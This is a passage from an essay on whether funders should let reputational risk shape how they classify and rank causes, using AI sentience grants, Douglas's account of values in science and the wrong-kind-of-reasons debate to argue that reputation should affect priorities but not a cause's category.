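So the first premise is too strict if it implies that every problem has one correct category. It is more plausible if it claims only that a funder's categories should help its staff judge and manage the work. Classifying causes for administrative convenience meets that standard, because an unqualified or overworked manager will judge proposals badly. Classifying them to avoid embarrassment usually doesn't help staff in this way. If a foundation put AI sentience in a "controversial" programme with drug policy and assisted dying, for example, its staff would have to compare projects that had nothing in common except the complaints they attracted.

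Reputation can still affect how staff handle a grant. A controversial project may need a lawyer or a press officer, and a funder can label it so that those people see it. The label does no harm as long as the funder still classifies the project by subject and doesn't use the label to decide which proposals it competes with.

### Backlash caused by the work itself

Reputational risk doesn't always depend on who the donor is. If research on digital minds makes AI safety look silly, as Moskovitz feared, some of the harm will occur whoever funds it. Any harm that would remain if the donor were anonymous is an effect of the research itself.

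However, a study's effects need not change what kind of study it is. A drug trial that makes its volunteers ill is still a drug trial, and the people deciding whether to stop it should understand drugs. Similarly, a study of pain in language models is still a study of pain even if it damages AI safety's image. The damage may be a good reason not to fund the study, but it doesn't make experts on AI catastrophe better judges of the experiments.

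Backlash is relevant to classification when dealing with it is a large part of the job. A television campaign for chatbot rights would need people who understand public opinion, so a funder might reasonably send the proposal to a communications team. Public reaction matters in this case because it changes the expertise the project requires, which is consistent with the argument.

### The argument that every consequence counts

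Someone who wants to do as much good as possible should care about all the consequences of a decision, including what other people will think of it. Berger accepts something like this about funding in general. He told Smith that "being weird is a cost", though he also thought it natural and healthy for philanthropy to support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack majority support.

Classifying a cause has consequences too. When Coefficient Giving launches a fund, it expects its multi-year commitment to show other funders that it is serious, and thinks this can help establish a neglected area as a legitimate priority. If a heading can make a cause respectable, it can presumably also draw attention to a cause the funder would rather keep quiet. A funder deciding between "AI sentience" and "AI safety" should therefore weigh all the consequences of each heading, including hostile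 articles.

It is hard to dispute that all consequences count, but each should count only once. A funder can consider reputational harm when it sets priorities, using the spillover test or a similar one, or when it decides which donor should pay. If it has already used the same harm to choose the cause's category, which determines the budget and the standard of comparison, it counts that harm twice.

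Suppose eight proposals would cost $1 million each and do 12, 9, 7, 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 units of good, and the funder can get 4 units per million elsewhere. If reputation didn't matter, the funder should fund all eight. Now suppose bad publicity would cancel half the good that each grant does. A grant must then do 8 units of good directly to be worth 4 overall, so the funder should double its bar and fund only the first two.

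Instead, the funder puts the proposals in a category whose budget it has cut from $8 million to $4 million because the subject is embarrassing. That covers only the best four proposals, so a grant now has to do at least 6 units of good to be funded. The category's manager also finds the subject embarrassing and doubles this minimum to 12 units.

| What the funder does | Good a grant must do | Grants made | Money spent |
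|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reputation | 4 units | 8 | $8 million |
| Doubles the bar | 8 units | 2 | $2 million |
| Halves the budget | 6 units | 4 | $4 million |
| Halves the budget, then doubles the new bar | 12 units | 1 | $1 million |

The proposal worth 9 units gets nothing, although it would still have been worth 4.5 after the bad publicity, more than the money would achieve elsewhere. This can happen without anyone being foolish. The manager allowed for a real harm without realising that whoever set the budget had already done so. If the manager had known this and doubled the original bar of 4, two grants would have been made, which is the right number.

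Some reputational harm doesn't grow with the number of grants, because critics object to the programme's existence. The eight grants together would do 53 units of good, 21 more than the 32 the same money would do elsewhere. The funder should therefore make all eight grants if having the programme would do 10 units of harm, and none if it would do 25. In either case, raising the bar for each grant would be a mistake.

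Other donors' fear of ridicule can even count in a cause's favour, because it can leave the cause neglected, and neglectedness is one of Coefficient's criteria for choosing causes. A donor who worries less about ridicule may therefore find better opportunities in such a field.

That leaves the publicity a heading attracts. A funder can reduce it by choosing a dull name or not advertising the programme, without changing who reads the proposals or what they compete with. The name shouldn't mislead people about what the money is for, but foundations don't have to feature their most provocative work prominently.

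Keeping reputational risk separate from a cause's category also makes the risk easier to reassess. Suppose a foundation put AI sentience in a low-budget category because people were ridiculing the topic. A few years later its records might show only the low budget, and nobody would know to raise it once the ridicule stopped. Separation also helps advisers with several clients, because donors differ in their exposure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, for example, describes a "growing multidonor orientation". An adviser that has built one client's exposure into the category can't easily give another client a ranking without it.

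### What Douglas's distinction adds

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about values. They generally agree that values may influence which questions scientists study. The traditional ideal is that social and ethical values should not influence how scientists decide what the evidence shows. In *Values in Science*, Douglas rejects this ideal and distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to use a method because it would cause monkeys extreme suffering. It has an indirect role when it helps someone decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

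One of Douglas's examples, drawn from her earlier paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), concerns liver slides from rats that had been given dioxin, a pollutant, for two years. Toxicologists disagreed about whether some of the slides showed malignant changes, benign changes or nothing much, and repeating the study with better methods would have cost millions of dollars. Douglas thinks they could properly consider the consequences of error when deciding how certain to be before calling a change malignant. She rules out calling a change benign because they would like dioxin to be safe, which would be wishful thinking.

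Douglas allows values a direct role in the choice of projects, so reputation could have a direct role in deciding what to fund and who should pay, but only an indirect role in classification. If staff are fairly sure that a proposal belongs under AI safety, but a mistake would be embarrassing, they can ask someone else to read it. They can't treat their wish for it to belong there as a reason to put it there.

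People's reasons are often hidden, sometimes from themselves. Douglas suggests looking for patterns, such as whether a scientist's claims change in response to new evidence. The same check would work on a foundation. If it relabels a project after a bad news story but doesn't reconsider the label when the project's aims and methods change, it is probably basing the classification on reputation.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the toxicologists were trying to find out something about the rats, whereas a grant has no hidden category to discover. Designing a set of categories is more like choosing a research method, and Douglas allows values a direct role in that choice too. A foundation could therefore cite her to defend categories it had designed partly to avoid embarrassment.

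Her distinction is more useful once the categories exist. If a foundation defines AI safety as work to prevent catastrophes caused by AI, whether a proposal fits that definition is largely a factual question, and wanting it to fit is not evidence that it does.

A conference abstract, *Pluralism about Kinds and the Role of Non-Epistemic Values* (2022), describes an approach closer to what a foundation needs. On this view, the world contains more real kinds of thing than scientists will ever have the resources to study. They use values connected with knowledge to identify the kinds, and other values can help them decide which ones to focus on. A foundation's staff could likewise describe a cause without regard to its reputation, then consider its reputation when deciding whether to work on it.

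Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, finds that Douglas's proposal can be interpreted in two ways. He prefers to ask whether a value advances the goals of an assessment, provided that scientists are open about those goals. As Douglas summarises Elliott's position, scientists who prefer a fast test to an accurate one should say so and use the fast one. By that standard, the worst thing about classifying a grant for the sake of appearances would be concealing the reason. That seems partly right, but an honest explanation wouldn't give the grant proposal a qualified reviewer.

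### The wrong kind of reason

Philosophers of value discuss a related puzzle about reasons for attitudes. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) quotes an example from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in which a rich and generous but touchy man will give less to a friend he suspects of envying his possessions. The friend therefore has a good reason not to envy him, but that reason has nothing to do with whether the possessions are enviable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason.

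A donor who is touchy about AI sentience gives an adviser a reason to avoid the subject, but the donor's feelings have no bearing on whether it is important. Some philosophers think incentives never give anyone a reason to desire something bad, only a reason to try to desire it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*. They would presumably say the adviser has a reason to talk himself into believing that a study of machine pain is really about safety, but no reason to believe it.

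But classifying a grant is an action, and incentives are good reasons for actions. If writing "AI safety" on a form keeps a programme from losing its donor, that is a real advantage. An objection to the label has to be that it misleads people or sends the proposal to the wrong readers.

The comparison also fails when the work itself causes the backlash. The rich man's resentment doesn't affect his possessions, but an angry public can undo some of the good a grant does, which makes the grant less worth funding. Reputational harm is then the right kind of reason to give the grant a low priority, but still the wrong kind of reason to change its subject.

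There is also no agreed way to tell the two kinds of reason apart. Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from having the attitude. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that this distinction helps only a little, and they are unsure whether the problem has a solution. Funders face a similar difficulty, because anyone can redescribe a donor's embarrassment as the cause's tendency to embarrass donors. A more useful test is to ask what would change if the donor were different.

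### Four cases

A foundation makes a mistake if it classifies a proposal to test whether language models have anything like pain as AI safety only because that sounds safer. Reviewers will either judge the proposal by its contribution to preventing catastrophe, which may be nil, or quietly excuse it from the standard that every other proposal has to meet. Outsiders who add up spending on AI safety will get the wrong total. If a journalist later finds the grant, the label will add to the confusion that Moskovitz feared, because AI safety money will have paid for research on conscious machines.

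A grant's label alone doesn't prove that the funder chose it to avoid embarrassment. Open Philanthropy put its 2021 Montreal grants for research on AI consciousness in its focus area for AI risk, and no public evidence suggests that it did so for that reason. The project brought together machine-learning researchers, and Open Philanthropy already had staff who could assess them.

A proposal to study agreements with AI systems, such as the payments for honesty that participants discussed in the 2024 thread, is different. The systems would not need legal rights, because donors could set up a foundation, run by people known for honouring their obligations and instructed to do what the AI wanted. The critic who expected an AI to suspect a trick pointed out that developers can alter its internal workings directly, so making it believe a sham offer would probably be easier than making a real offer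 that it believed.

None of this depends on whether the AI feels anything. The questions are about incentives, deception and control, so people who work on AI safety should assess them. One sceptic about AI sentience thought such deals were a fairly separate issue, though one that others might be studying under the title "AI sentience". The proposal belongs under AI safety, and it doesn't matter that this also sounds more respectable. A funder can check its motives by asking whether it would make the same choice if AI safety were the more embarrassing heading. If part of the project asks whether breaking a promise to an AI would wrong it, someone who works on moral patienthood should read that part.

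A donor can decline to fund research on AI sentience for lack of conviction without changing how the cause is classified. It would be a mistake, though, to present that lack of conviction as a finding that the research is unimportant. One participant in the 2024 thread thought it proper for people who wholeheartedly believe in a project to support it, and accepted that PR concerns could be a legitimate obstacle to wholehearted support. The participant expected the best projects to find donors who believed in them more, but worried that some great ones would suffer in the meantime. This is a reasonable view of what a donor may do, but it gives applicants no assurance that a more enthusiastic donor exists.

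In the last case, an adviser thinks AI sentience is among the most promising causes but omits it from public rankings because the adviser's main donor objects. This is the worst of the four, because the ranking misinforms people who have no connection with that donor. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for research on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had always intended Coefficient's research on causes as "shared infrastructure" for any donors with similar principles. Other donors can't use research that way if the adviser has silently removed causes that its main donor dislikes. The adviser could avoid the problem by calling the list "causes our main donor will fund", or by ranking the cause honestly and then recommending it only to other clients.

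There is no evidence that Coefficient has let reputation decide how it classifies a cause. The closest thing is a disagreement in the 2024 thread. An anonymous participant who claimed to have sources said that Open Philanthropy's staff had heard "we are not doing XYZ anymore", when they should have heard that Moskovitz and Tuna no longer wanted to fund it. On that account, the donors' preference had become Open Philanthropy's policy. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was already open to funding such areas if a new donor wanted to, and noted that his post had invited donors to get in touch.

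An adviser may also leave a cause out because its staff haven't studied it. Research takes staff time, and it is reasonable to spend less of that time on causes that no client will fund. But if a ranking omits both the causes the adviser never investigated and the ones it investigated and rejected, readers can't tell them apart.

### What funders should disclose

Moskovitz preferred to explain less, or be "less legible", because he thought people in effective altruism treated each explanation as an opening for a longer fight ("give an inch, fight a mile"). He later clarified that he was worried mainly about attacks from within the movement. He said people wanted to debate exactly where he had drawn the borders, both in public and in his private messages.

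The thread partly supports him, since his remark about the *Terminator* films led to a long dispute over what he had meant. But another participant told him that some of his statements were so short that people could read them in many ways. Some of the dispute arose because he said too little, and a fuller explanation might have saved him time.

The opposing worry is that people mistake a donor's preferences for findings. One commenter had met people who took Open Philanthropy's division of its budget "far too seriously", assuming they would reach the same conclusion about their own money or time. The commenter wanted regular reminders that many of the organization's high-level assessments depended on the often private opinions of Moskovitz, Tuna and its executives.

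A second participant felt that Open Philanthropy's public statements, though true, had become so carefully worded to be defensible that they were harder to learn from. Someone else asked whether Open Philanthropy could no longer do what it thought most effective, or had never thought the areas it abandoned were the most effective. An outside donor would draw opposite lessons from those two answers.

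Such misunderstandings could cost a small field a lot of money. Coefficient now directs at least $200 million a year from other donors. If a misunderstanding kept even 1% of that from going to digital minds, the field would lose at least $2 million a year, about a third of its estimated annual cost. The 1% is invented, but a funder that influences other donors can do more damage through a small effect on them than its own refusal did.

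How much explanation a funder owes therefore depends on how much other people rely on its judgment. Private donors spending their own money owe strangers an accurate description of what the decision was about, but not a full account of their motives. Good Ventures gave most of that description in 2024 when it denied that its decision reflected the value of the grantees' work. It thereby told other donors not to treat the refusal as a verdict on that work, and gave critics very little to attack.

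Good Ventures could also have listed the areas it was leaving. A list would have started some arguments about what each area included, but readers compiled one anyway, so omitting it probably saved little trouble.

An adviser should disclose more, especially if it publishes research for others to use. For any cause that readers might expect to find in its rankings, it should say whether it studied the cause and thought poorly of it, hasn't studied it, or thinks well of it but has no client who wants to fund it. It needn't say whether the client was embarrassed, busy or unconvinced. Leaving out the reason also protects the field, because a public note that a donor found AI sentience too embarrassing could put off the next donor. One participant wanted a more specific disclosure, listing the grants that staff would have recommended if Good Ventures had not changed its policy. Such a list would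 be very useful to other donors, but it should include only applicants who agree to appear on it.

Advisers already publish research that could largely serve this purpose. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, announced a short investigation of hepatitis D to estimate how much harm the disease does, learn about the barriers to dealing with it and look for things to fund. An adviser could publish the same kind of study on AI sentience even if its largest client had ruled the subject out, and leave the client's reasons out of the study. But the client would probably be paying for much of the staff time, and might object to that too.
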